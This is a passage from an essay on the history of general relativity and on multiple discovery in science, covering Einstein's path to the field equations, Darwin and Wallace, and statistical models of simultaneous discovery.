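One degree of longitude covers about 111 kilometres at the equator but about 56 kilometres at the latitude of Oslo. Anyone with a table of such conversion factors for every place can calculate real distances from map coordinates. In the 1820s Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that these factors also determine how a surface curves. Surveyors could therefore discover that the Earth is round without looking at it from outside.

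Bernhard Riemann extended this idea in 1854 to spaces with any number of dimensions, which made it possible to describe curved spaces that nobody can picture. In 1869 Elwin Bruno Christoffel worked out how to compare quantities at neighbouring points independently of the choice of coordinates. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita turned these results into a systematic calculus around 1900. Their calculus made it possible to write equations that keep the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance.

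These mathematicians did not supply a theory of gravity. The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford suggested in the 1870s that matter might be connected with curved space, but according to MathPages, he, Gauss and Riemann had not thought of treating time as one of the dimensions.

### The physics

In Newton's theory, a body's inertial mass is its resistance to acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. All bodies fall equally fast only if the two are equal. Newton confirmed this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös later reached about one part in a billion, according to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Eötvös's work made it reasonable to treat the equality as exact and look for a reason behind it. Einstein may not have needed the measurement, though, since he recalled in 1933 that he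 had been convinced of the equality before he heard of Eötvös's experiments.

Astronomers had found the one known failure of Newton's law in the orbit of Mercury. The planet's elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets explains most of this shift, but Urbain Le Verrier found in 1859 that about 38 arcseconds were left over, and Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882. Most astronomers suspected unseen matter near the Sun, perhaps a small planet, which they named Vulcan. Einstein could use the unexplained shift to test a new theory.

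Hermann Minkowski, who had taught Einstein mathematics, recast special relativity in 1907 and 1908 as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime. Two observers may disagree about the time and the distance between two events, but they agree about the combination

d*s*² = *c*²d*t*² − d*x*² − d*y*² − d*z*².

This formula gives distances in a flat spacetime, much as Pythagoras's theorem does on a flat sheet of paper. Physicists could therefore use Riemann's geometry to describe a curved version of that spacetime.

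In 1911, Max von Laue developed a description of matter that a relativistic equation for gravity could use as its source. Newton had used the density of mass, but in special relativity density depends on the observer, and energy and pressure also have inertia. Laue generalised a construction that Minkowski had used for electromagnetic fields, and combined energy, momentum, pressure and stress in the stress-energy tensor, a set of ten numbers that change according to a fixed rule when the coordinates change.

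### From a falling man to ten potentials

In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity for a yearbook, Einstein realized that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Someone in a closed box accelerating upwards through empty space, by contrast, sees dropped objects fall to the floor at the same rate as one another, just as on Earth. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small box can distinguish this acceleration from gravity. This is the equivalence principle, and it gives a reason to expect inertial and gravitational mass to be equal, which had previously seemed a coincidence.

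Einstein could immediately draw conclusions from the equivalence between gravity and acceleration. A ray of light that crosses a box accelerating upwards seems to curve downwards, so gravity must bend light. By a similar argument, a clock near the floor runs slower than one near the ceiling. In December 1907 he told a friend that he also hoped to explain Mercury's orbit.

Einstein then worked mainly on quantum problems until 1911 (Straumann, 2011, *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*). That year, also the cutoff date in a proposed test of AI systems, he realised that astronomers could measure the bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse. He predicted a little over 0.8 arcseconds, half the value given by his finished theory. Johann von Soldner had reached almost the same figure around 1801 by treating light as fast Newtonian particles, but hardly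 anyone remembered his paper.

The equivalence principle also implied that the speed of light varies with the strength of gravity. Early in 1912 Max Abraham, who had worked on the same problems as Einstein before 1905, claimed to derive this from a simple four-dimensional version of Newton's equation. Einstein was surprised, and soon objected that Abraham's calculus assumed a constant speed of light. Abraham had to retreat to a version of Minkowski's formula that holds only over infinitely small distances. According to Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, the exchange pushed Einstein to develop his own theory of gravitational fields that do not change over time, and he used the same formula.

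In March 1912, Einstein replaced his first equation, which was a few weeks old, with one in which the energy of the gravitational field is itself a source of gravity, so twice the mass does not produce exactly twice the field. He also considered a rotating disc. Measuring rods laid along its rim contract because they move lengthwise, while rods laid along its radius do not, so the circumference is not π times the diameter. Rotation is a form of acceleration, so if acceleration resembles gravity, gravity should change geometry as well.

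At some point in 1912 Einstein replaced the fixed coefficients in Minkowski's formula (*c*² and −1) with ten quantities that can vary from place to place, and treated these quantities, now called the metric, as the gravitational field. Newton had needed only one quantity, the potential. Nobody else had taken this decisive step, although Einstein noticed that the ten quantities resembled Gauss's conversion factors, which he remembered from a lecture course. He still had no equation to determine them from the matter present.

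### Grossmann and the Zurich notebook

In August 1912 Einstein moved back to Zurich, where his former classmate Marcel Grossmann was now a professor of mathematics. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (Weinstein, 2023) describes how Einstein, as a student, had often skipped mathematics lectures and studied for his exams from Grossmann's notes. Another friend recalled that Einstein, back in Zurich, told Grossmann, "you have to help me, or else I'll go crazy!"

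Grossmann found the work of Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita for Einstein. Historians credit him with more than Einstein did. In July 1915 Einstein wrote that Grossmann had only guided him through the literature and had "contributed nothing of substance to the results". Sauer shows that Grossmann recognised Einstein's ten quantities as the components of a tensor, which nobody had made clear before. Grossmann extended Ricci and Levi-Civita's calculus to tensors of mixed type and was apparently the first to use the word "tensor" in this general sense. He also proved that the equation Einstein had guessed for the energy and momentum of matter is generally covariant. This settled how matter moves once the metric is known, which was half of the problem.

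For the other half, Einstein needed a tensor built from the metric that could equal the stress-energy tensor. In his surviving notebook from the winter of 1912–13, Grossmann's name appears beside the Riemann tensor, which describes curvature completely. That tensor has too many components, but adding some of them together gives the Ricci tensor, which has ten. Einstein and Grossmann tried setting it proportional to the stress-energy tensor.

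The result had to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. One term in the Ricci tensor corresponded to Newton's law, but there were three others, and Einstein wrote beneath them that they "should vanish". He could remove them by restricting the coordinates, but this restriction and the conservation of energy together required matter to have the same density everywhere, so the equations could not describe even a single star. Einstein then corrected the equations by subtracting half of the metric's trace, the sum of its diagonal components. Straumann points out that the corrected equation is exactly the weak-field form of the final theory.

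Einstein gave up this equation because in it a weak, unchanging field curves space as well as time. His earlier theory had assumed flat space, and he was wrongly convinced that Newton's law required it. In one second, Mercury moves about 48 kilometres through space but, in Minkowski's units, 300,000 kilometres through time. The time part of the metric therefore determines its path almost completely, and the curvature of space adds only a tiny correction, which is part of the missing 43 arcseconds.

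Others had supplied the mathematics and Einstein had found nearly the right equation, but he rejected it because of a wrong assumption about space from his earlier work. He kept that assumption although he had warned in a 1912 paper that space might not be flat. Straumann estimates that these difficulties delayed the theory by about three years.

### The mistaken theory of 1913

In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a theory usually called the *Entwurf* (German for "outline"). Einstein wrote the physical part and Grossmann the mathematical part. According to *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, the only element of the final theory it lacked was field equations that hold in all coordinate systems. Einstein had constructed the *Entwurf* equations from the conservation of energy and Newton's law instead of from the Riemann tensor, and they held only in certain coordinates.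 He told Lorentz that this restriction was an ugly dark spot in the theory.

Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what the new equations implied for Mercury. They obtained about 18 arcseconds a century, 5/12 of the value Einstein later found. That was too little, but Einstein did not abandon the theory.

Einstein persuaded himself that generally covariant equations, which hold in all coordinates, were impossible. He imagined a region of spacetime containing no matter, and relabelled the points inside this "hole" but not those outside. If the equations were generally covariant, the metrics before and after the relabelling would both be solutions, although the matter outside had not changed. Matter would then fail to determine the gravitational field, which he could not accept.

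The two solutions describe the same physical situation. Two particles that collide in one also collide in the other, and only the coordinates of the meeting point differ. Einstein wrote to Besso in January 1916 that the argument had been correct except for its conclusion. Grossmann's mathematics could not have prevented this mistake, because it was about what coordinates mean in physics.

### November 1915 and Hilbert

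In the summer of 1915 Einstein lectured on his unfinished theory in Göttingen, where the mathematician David Hilbert became interested in it. That autumn Einstein lost confidence in the 1913 equations. They gave the wrong value for the precession of Mercury's orbit, they did not treat rotation as a gravitational field, and his proof that they were the only possible equations had turned out to be faulty.

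He presented four papers to the Prussian Academy in Berlin, one a week. On 4 November he returned to an expression derived from the Ricci tensor, which Grossmann had shown him three years earlier and they had then discarded. On 11 November he used the full Ricci tensor. On 18 November he explained Mercury's orbit. The old problem with the density of matter had returned, and at first he took it as an interesting clue to what matter is made of, since electromagnetic fields satisfy the restriction and many physicists hoped that all matter was electromagnetic. On 25 November he removed it with a term like the one he had tried in 1912, and the equations were complete:

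*R*ₘₙ − ½*g*ₘₙ*R* = *κT*ₘₙ.

Here *g*ₘₙ is the metric, *R*ₘₙ is the Ricci tensor, *R* is its trace, *T*ₘₙ is the stress-energy tensor, and *κ* is a constant proportional to Newton's gravitational constant. The left side describes curvature and the right side describes matter.

Mathematicians had already published identities, named after Luigi Bianchi, that show why energy conservation requires the term with ½. Einstein did not know them, so part of his work went into finding something that was already in print.

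In 1912 Einstein had the mathematically natural equation but dropped it for physical reasons, and he returned to it in 1915 largely because the alternative had failed. He later said that mathematical beauty had led him to the theory, but *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) calls this a myth that historians have refuted using his notebooks and letters.

Hilbert submitted a derivation of the field equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein's last paper, but Hilbert's paper was not published until March 1916. In the 1990s historians found printer's proofs of it dated 6 December. The proofs differ from the published version and part of a sheet is missing, so scholars still argue about what Hilbert had derived by 20 November. Einstein complained to a friend that a colleague was trying to appropriate the theory, but he made peace with Hilbert in December.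 Straumann reconstructs the calculations in Einstein's November papers and sees no reason to suspect that Einstein took the last term from Hilbert, because it follows easily from equations Einstein already had.

Hilbert never claimed the theory as his own. Pauli wrote in 1921 that Hilbert had found the equations independently, but only for one speculative theory of matter and from a principle that he simply assumed. Einstein told Hilbert on 18 November 1915 that writing down covariant equations was easy, and that recognising them as a generalisation of Newton's law had been hard. Einstein had an interest in saying so, but his notebook supports him, because it shows that he had failed at this step in 1912.

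### The 43 arcseconds

In modern notation, general relativity makes the perihelion of a planet advance on each orbit by an angle, in radians, of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)).

*G* is Newton's constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *a* half the length of the ellipse, and *e* its eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle. For the Sun, *GM*/*c*² is a length of about 1.48 kilometres, and multiplying it by 6π gives 27.8 kilometres. For Mercury, *a* is 57.9 million kilometres and *e* is 0.206, so *a*(1 − *e*²) is about 55.5 million kilometres. The advance is then

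27.8 / 55,500,000 ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit,

or about a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury takes 88 days to go round the Sun, so it completes about 415 orbits in a century. Over that time the advance adds up to 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ radians. One radian is about 206,265 arcseconds, which makes 43 arcseconds a century.

The formula has no adjustable constant, so Einstein could not have tuned it to fit. He did the calculation within days of giving up the 1913 theory. His speed puzzled historians until they studied his earlier notes. As *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) explains, he and Besso had worked out the method in 1913, and he could reuse it with the new equations. He added a term to the equations a week later, but the result stayed the same because that term makes no difference in the empty space around the Sun.

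A wrong theory could also give the correct number. Paul Gerber, a schoolteacher, had published the same formula in 1898. He assumed that gravity travels at the speed of light, but according to MathPages, his formula does not follow from his assumptions, and his theory would predict one and a half times the correct bending of starlight. Newcomb's figure had been public for sixteen years by then, so anyone proposing a formula knew what it had to produce. Einstein knew it too, but he took his equations from a theory he had built for other reasons.

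### Which steps needed Einstein

Pauli said that general relativity, unlike special relativity, was Einstein's work alone, done "without simultaneous contributions by other researchers". *Genesis of general relativity* (2016) calls it a community effort that Einstein clearly dominated. Weinstein takes a middle position, arguing that Grossmann and Besso contributed substantially but that the basic framework was Einstein's.

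The history of the individual steps supports Weinstein. Other people had supplied the geometry, flat spacetime, the stress-energy tensor and the figure for Mercury. Einstein supplied the equivalence principle and the idea that the metric is the gravitational field. Before he had the final equations, Abraham tried to derive a consequence of the equivalence principle in 1912, and Hilbert started from the idea about the metric in 1915. General relativity was a leap in a way that special relativity was not, because Einstein had to supply missing prerequisites himself and then combine them with the rest.

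Einstein did not have to wait for any measurement. Newcomb's figure dated from 1882, and by 1911 the last of the main tools from physics was in print. He spent the remaining years thinking, much of that time in the wrong direction. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests that an AI system could have caught the flat-space error by checking which of Einstein's assumptions conflicted, though he doubts that a language model could have come up with the equivalence principle. He did not test either claim.

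Hilbert's paper is weak evidence that Einstein was replaceable. If Einstein had stopped work in October 1915, Hilbert or someone else would probably have completed the equations within months. But Hilbert learned of the problem, including the ten potentials, from Einstein's lectures, so his near-simultaneous result is little help in estimating how long physicists would have needed if Einstein had stopped in 1906.

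### Nordström's rival theory

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström tried a more cautious approach in 1912 and 1913. He kept flat spacetime and a single potential, and changed Newton's equation only as much as special relativity required. In his improved theory, the source of gravity is the trace of the stress-energy tensor, a single number that all observers agree on. According to Giulini and Straumann (2006), in *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century*, Laue had pointed out to Einstein that this was the natural choice for such a theory.

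*Massive Nordström Scalar (Density) Gravities from Universal Coupling* (2010) describes Nordström's theory as a serious competitor for some years. Einstein's objections to such theories were not all sound. In 1913 he used a thought experiment to argue that they violate the conservation of energy. Straumann replies that they cannot, because of a theorem Emmy Noether published in 1918. Einstein was right that in a simple version of such a theory, a body falls more slowly if it also moves sideways. But Giulini and Straumann find that he was wrong to think its internal energy has a similar effect.

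In the winter of 1913–14 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker, a former student of Lorentz, rewrote Nordström's theory as geometry. They multiplied the flat metric by a factor that depends on the potential. Clocks and rods then change with the strength of gravity, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths in the stretched spacetime. In this form, Nordström's equation makes *R*, a single number describing the curvature at each point, proportional to the trace *T*. *More about scalar gravity* (2016) calls this the first purely geometric description of gravity.

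The theory's geometry implies that the Sun does not bend light. Along a ray of light, d*s*² is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so light takes the same path as in flat spacetime. The theory also predicts that Mercury's perihelion should move backwards by a sixth of Einstein's value, or about 7 arcseconds a century. The Mercury prediction already conflicted with observations, and British eclipse expeditions ruled out the prediction for light in 1919.

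Nordström's theory could perhaps have led someone else to general relativity, since a physicist who had the Einstein–Fokker version might well have asked what happens if the metric can vary in other ways than by a single factor. But Einstein and Fokker wrote that version with the tools of the 1913 theory, as *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012) recounts, so without Einstein it would probably not have existed in 1914. *An overview of field theories of gravity* (2024) claims that the work on Nordström's theory was essential for Einstein's return to general covariance, but he defended the 1913 equations for more than a year afterwards, which fits the claim poorly.

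### The route through particle physics

Physicists later derived Einstein's equations without starting from the equivalence principle or curved spacetime. In quantum theory, every force field has an associated particle, and each type of particle has a spin, a fixed number such as 0, ½, 1 or 2 that describes how its field changes under rotation. The photon, the particle of light, has spin 1.

The properties of gravity narrow down the spin of its particle, the graviton. *Higher spin m≠0 excitations on curved backgrounds and cosmological supergravity* (2021) summarises the reasoning. Fields with half-integer spin do not produce forces on large scales. Spin 0 gives Nordström's theory, in which the Sun does not bend light. A spin-1 field would make masses repel, as like charges do, but masses attract. Fields with spin above 2 are inconsistent, which leaves spin 2. Gravity's unlimited range means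 the graviton has no mass.

Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli published the equation for a free massless field of spin 2 in 1939. To produce gravity, the field must respond to the energy and momentum of matter. But the field has energy of its own, so it must also respond to itself. Adding a term for this changes the field's energy, which requires a further term, and so on without end. Light avoids this problem because it has no electric charge. Together, the terms give Einstein's equations, and the field behaves exactly like a curved metric. Richard Feynman, who derived the theory this way in lectures in 1962 and 1963, called the geometric interpretation "just marvelous".

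Robert Kraichnan made the first attempt in 1946–47, according to *From Gravitons to Gravity*, but Suraj Gupta was the first to publish, in the 1950s. Steven Weinberg followed in 1965 with a derivation from quantum theory. In 1970, Stanley Deser found a way to add up the infinite series in one short step.

Physicists disagree about how much these derivations prove. *Einstein's Equations for Spin 2 Mass 0 from Noether's Converse Hilbertian Assertion* (2016) concludes that Einstein's theory is basically the only option, because the alternatives are unstable. The 2021 summary criticizes the early attempts, dismissing Gupta's as "pure handwaving" and objecting that Feynman assumed general covariance, which amounts to assuming the answer. *Unimodular gravity and general relativity from graviton self-interactions* (2014) points out that a field can respond to itself in many ways that may not be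 equivalent. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) says that Deser proved that the construction works but not that its result is unique.

Even so, this alternative route has very different prerequisites. Nobody could have taken it in 1915, because it needs quantum mechanics, which dates from the mid-1920s, and a classification of particles by mass and spin, which Eugene Wigner published in 1939. Everyone who did take it also already knew the equations they were trying to reach, and this must have helped them decide which terms to keep and when to stop.

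### How long without Einstein

Guesses about when general relativity would have appeared without Einstein vary widely. *The Riddle of Gravitation* (2011) says that it could have taken another hundred years or more, and that several people would probably have contributed. *Understanding General Relativity after 100 years* (2016) says that nobody would have asked for a new theory of gravity until astronomers discovered quasars, extremely bright and distant objects, in the 1960s. Giulini and Straumann suppose that the theory would have come much later and in a non-geometrical form. By contrast, *Why Einstein (Had I been born in 1844!)?* speculates that a young person in the 1860s could have reached both relativity theories by pure thought.

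These are physicists' remarks, and none of them rests on historical research into what other people were working on. The claim about quasars is also hard to reconcile with the record. Abraham and Nordström were both looking for a new theory of gravity by 1912, because special relativity had made Newton's untenable. Weinstein's judgement does rest on documents, but it concerns how much credit each person deserves and can't be converted into a number of years.

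The spin-2 route gives a rough limit on how long general relativity would have been delayed without Einstein. Its main prerequisites existed by 1939, and Kraichnan was working on it in 1947. Without Einstein, physicists would have had less reason to try it and no known answer to aim for. But they would have had Nordström's relativistic theory of gravity, which predicted that Mercury's perihelion would shift in the wrong direction, and particle physicists would eventually have asked how a spin-2 field behaves. A delay of two to five decades seems more likely than a century, but this too is a guess, and it assumes that physics would otherwise have developed much as it did.

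## Natural selection and discoveries made more than once

Estimates of how long general relativity would have taken without Einstein are guesses, because nobody else was close to the theory before he explained what he was looking for. Natural selection provides better evidence, since Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at it independently.

Natural selection explains how living things come to suit their surroundings although nobody designs them. Individuals of the same species differ, and their young tend to inherit the differences. Many die before they can breed, so those with a helpful difference leave more young on average, and the difference spreads. Suppose one moth in a hundred is better camouflaged than the rest, and these moths leave 5% more young than the others. If the young simply take after their parents, half the moths will have the better camouflage after about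 94 generations.

### Darwin and Wallace

Darwin sailed round the world on HMS *Beagle* from 1831 to 1836 and sent home plants, animals and fossils. In 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told him that the mockingbirds he had collected on different Galápagos islands belonged to three separate species, all similar to birds of the American mainland. Darwin began a notebook on how species change that July, and found the mechanism, natural selection, in the autumn of 1838. He wrote a short sketch in 1842 and a longer essay in 1844, but published neither, and then spent eight years studying barnacles.

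Wallace, who was almost fourteen years younger than Darwin, had left school at fourteen and made his living selling specimens to museums and collectors. He spent four years in the Amazon and in 1854 went to the Malay Archipelago, now mostly Indonesia and Malaysia. In 1855 he published a paper arguing that every new species appears close in place and time to a similar older one. He thought of natural selection during a bout of fever in February 1858, wrote it up within days and posted the essay to Darwin.

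Darwin had by then written more than half of a long book on the subject. He told the geologist Charles Lyell that if Wallace had seen Darwin's 1842 sketch, he "could not have made a better short abstract". The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) quotes Darwin's letters to Lyell in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. They show Darwin torn between resentment at losing "my priority of many years' standing" and shame at caring about it. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker presented Wallace's essay to the Linnean Society in London on 1 July 1858, with extracts from Darwin's unpublished writings. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859.

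The two men shared three important prerequisites. The first was an argument by the economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that human populations double every 25 years if nothing stops them, far faster than farmers can increase the supply of food. Darwin read Malthus just before he found the mechanism, and Wallace remembered the argument during the fever. It applies even better to animals, which cannot grow more food. If every pair of birds rears four young, their number doubles each generation, and a single pair has about two million living descendants after twenty generations. Bird populations don't grow like this, so most young birds must die before they breed.

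Lyell's geology allowed enough time for natural selection to work. In *Principles of Geology*, published from 1830 to 1833, he argued that rivers, volcanoes and earthquakes had shaped the land by working at their present slow pace for an immense period. The 94 generations in the moth example take less than a century, but in a tree that needs 50 years to mature, the same small change would take 4,700 years. Lyell himself did not believe that species changed, and he argued against it at length in his second volume.

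Darwin and Wallace also relied on biogeography, the study of where species live. Neighbouring islands often have different but related species, even when the islands are similar. This pattern makes sense if the species' ancestors came from the same mainland and then changed separately, but not if each species was created to suit its surroundings. The evidence came from collecting voyages, which depended on naval surveys, colonial trade and a market for specimens. Wallace brought back more than 125,000 specimens from the Malay Archipelago. Collectors also needed specialists at home to identify what they found. Darwin did not recognise three kinds of mockingbird as separate species until Gould examined them.

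Darwin and Wallace reached natural selection by partly different routes. Darwin compared nature with pigeon breeders, who produce new varieties by choosing which birds to mate. Wallace's essay argued that domestic animals are a poor guide to wild ones, because many of their peculiarities would be fatal in the wild. The discovery therefore did not logically require the comparison with breeders, although Darwin used it. It may still have required Malthus's work, which both men used.

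### Wells and Matthew

Two authors had described the mechanism earlier, which shows how few prerequisites it needed. William Charles Wells, a London physician, read a paper to the Royal Society in 1813 about a white woman with patches of dark skin. He suggested that some of the first inhabitants of central Africa happened to resist the local diseases better than others, and multiplied while the others died out. He supposed that these people also happened to be dark, and he compared the process to how farmers improve their cattle. The paper appeared in print in 1818, after his death.

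In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, published *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture*, a book about growing trees for warships. In scattered passages, mostly in an appendix, he explained that organisms produce far more young than can live, that only those best suited to their circumstances survive to breed, and that new species can arise in this way. In 1860 he read a review of Darwin's book and wrote to a gardening magazine to claim priority. Darwin conceded in the same magazine that Matthew had anticipated him by many years, but added that nobody could be surprised that naturalists had missed his account.

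Wells applied natural selection only to human races and did not suggest that it could produce new species. Matthew did, but he gave almost no evidence. He also believed that worldwide catastrophes had repeatedly wiped out most life and that the survivors had then diversified. Neither man used the distribution of species as evidence of common ancestry, and neither developed the idea of natural selection further. Matthew wrote in 1860 that he had thought of it as a self-evident fact rather than a discovery.

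Wells arrived at natural selection without Lyell's geology, biogeography or a voyage. The bare mechanism was therefore within reach by 1813 at the latest, and Darwin and Wallace combined results that had been available for decades. They needed the voyages and the geology for the larger claim that this mechanism had produced the whole variety of life.

Merton points out that a discovery nobody notices has to be made again before it becomes part of a science, and that several discoverers have a better chance of being heard than one. Matthew's case fits this well, but the obscurity of his appendix cannot fully explain why his idea was overlooked. The papers by Darwin and Wallace also attracted little attention in 1858, even though the Linnean Society was the right audience. Most naturalists took the theory seriously only after Darwin had published a book full of evidence.

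### Biology without Darwin

In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian of biology Peter Bowler imagines that a storm swept the young Darwin off the deck of the *Beagle* and that book was never written. Bowler thinks naturalists would still have accepted evolution within a few decades, because fossils, embryos and the distribution of species all supported it. But they would have explained it differently, for instance by supposing that animals pass on traits they acquire through effort, or that life follows built-in trends. In his account, natural selection becomes important only in the early twentieth century, once biologists have begun to understand heredity.

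Wallace is the obvious difficulty for this account. Bowler replies that Wallace was a little-known collector who stayed in Asia until 1862, that he lacked the comparison with breeders, and that his essay was mainly about competition between varieties rather than individuals. The last point is doubtful, since Wallace used "variety" both for local races and for single unusual animals. Wallace had also planned a book on how species originate, and gave it up after he learned of Darwin's.

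Bowler's best evidence is that many biologists doubted natural selection until the 1920s or 1930s, although most had accepted evolution within about fifteen years of Darwin's book. Darwin could not persuade them, and Wallace would probably have found it harder. Bowler's estimate also has a firmer basis than the guesses about general relativity, because he studied what other biologists of the time believed and were working on. On his account, natural selection would still have been discovered without either one of the two men, but it might have had less early influence.

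### The lists

Auguste Comte and Friedrich Engels were among those who had already used multiple discovery to argue that discoveries are inevitable. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas supported the argument in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) with a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), calculus (Newton and Leibniz), sunspots, which four observers reported in 1611, and the telescope, which has nine claimants. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any particular inventor.

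Some entries are weak evidence. The list credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years apart, and credits Gregor Mendel's results on heredity to both Mendel and three botanists who found them again 35 years later. It also dates the contraction hypothesis to 1895 for both FitzGerald and Lorentz, years after each had proposed it. A long gap can show that a discovery did not depend on one person, but it also shows that the field could go a long time without it.

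Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later examined 264 cases closely. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), Merton counted 179 with two discoverers, 51 with three, 17 with four, 6 with five, 8 with six, 1 with seven and 2 with nine. He also claimed that in principle all discoveries are multiples, including those that seem to have only one discoverer.

One of Merton's reasons was that historians sometimes find a supposedly unique discovery in someone else's unpublished papers, such as Henry Cavendish's. Another was that some scientists abandon nearly finished work when a rival publishes first, and leave no record of it. Scientists also behave as if they expect rivals, keeping early results secret and hurrying into print. He mentions an American information service that aimed to spare biologists the distress of finding, just as they were about to submit a paper, that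 someone else had already done the work.

All this makes it likely that lists of multiples are far too short. It doesn't show that every discovery is a multiple. That claim is hard to disprove, because when historians find no second discoverer, one can always suppose that someone else would have made the discovery later if the first publication hadn't stopped them.

### Chance

The main objection to inevitability is that chance alone would produce many discoveries made more than once. Suppose 100 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of making a certain discovery. On average, one of them makes it, but the probability that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

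The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this idea in the 1970s. When many people each have a small and independent chance, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of discoverers is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is

*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ / *k*!,

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! counts as 1). With an average of 1, the probabilities are 37% for no discoverer, 37% for one, 18% for two and 8% for three or more. People therefore make only 63% of the available discoveries. Of those they do make, 58% have one discoverer, 29% have two and 13% have more.

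The same formula shows how many of Merton's 264 multiples should have each number of discoverers.

| Discoverers | Merton's count | Chance model, average of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The model's predictions are close to the actual counts for discoveries made by two, three or four people, which make up more than nine tenths of the list. The model also implies that, besides the 264 multiples, about 368 discoveries were made by one person and another 368 possible discoveries were made by nobody. Science could therefore produce a long list of multiples and still miss more than a third of what it could find.

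If discoveries were inevitable, the average number of discoverers per possible discovery would be much higher. With an average of 5, science would miss fewer than 1% of possible discoveries, and only about 3% of those it made would have a single discoverer. Lists of multiple discoveries cannot establish the true average, because they leave out single discoveries and nobody can list the missed ones. Merton's claim about hidden multiples therefore matters. If most apparently single discoveries had an unrecorded rival, the true average is well above 1.

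Merton partly answered the objection from chance, though he was not responding to Simonton's model. He argued that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed, and if few people work on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable". In Simonton's model, the average number of times a discovery is made would depend on how many people work on it. With three times as many equally able researchers, that average would rise from 1 to 3, and the share of missed discoveries would fall from 37% to 5%.

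He could also have replied that a missed discovery can usually still be made later. If each generation has the same chance of making it, 37% of discoveries are still missing after one generation but only 5% after three. Most discoveries would then be inevitable eventually, but a delay of two generations is long. How far a single mind could get ahead depends on the length of that delay.

### A test with 40 million papers

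Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, a preprint, looked for multiples without relying on historians' lists. They used a database of more than 40 million journal articles and a measure called the D-index, which compares how later authors cite a paper and the earlier works in its reference list:

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ).

*N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only the references. Suppose 80 later papers cite a paper without its references, 20 cite it together with its references, and 100 cite only the references. Its D-index is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3. A high value means later authors mostly stopped citing the older work once they had the new paper. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.88.

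Li and colleagues argue that a paper with a high D-index has replaced its most-cited reference as the answer to the same problem. Watson and Crick's most-cited reference, for example, was Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken three-stranded model of DNA. Li and colleagues treat two papers that replace the same reference as a multiple discovery. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a D-index above 0.2, and grouped them by the reference each had replaced.

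The group sizes did not follow a Poisson distribution, because there were too many large groups. The same was true of Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, and 880 from a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent accidents, and they agree with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable in the right intellectual conditions.

The first conclusion is well supported. Merton's 11 cases with six or more discoverers already suggest it, since the simple model predicts fewer than one. The second does not follow. A likely reason for the large groups is that some problems attract many researchers and others hardly any. Suppose half of all available discoveries have an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but the share of discoveries that nobody makes rises from 37% to 49%. For a given average,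 unequal attention makes discoveries less inevitable, because researchers working on a popular problem are not working on the others.

The measure also has weaknesses. The team reports that a high-scoring paper and the reference it replaced share a field label in 62% of cases, compared with 1.5% if labels were assigned at random, and takes this as evidence that the two address the same problem. But authors mostly cite work in their own field, so a paper and its reference would share a label more often than chance anyway, and two papers on molecular biology may have little else in common. The sample also contains only successful papers, so it cannot show how many possible discoveries nobody made.

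One of the team's main examples is also doubtful. They say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of Watson and Crick. Franklin had got a long way by herself, but Watson and Crick had used her measurements, and her paper appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as theirs. The team's other example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, is better. In 1936 they independently proved, by very different methods, that no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical question.

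### Whether it was the same discovery

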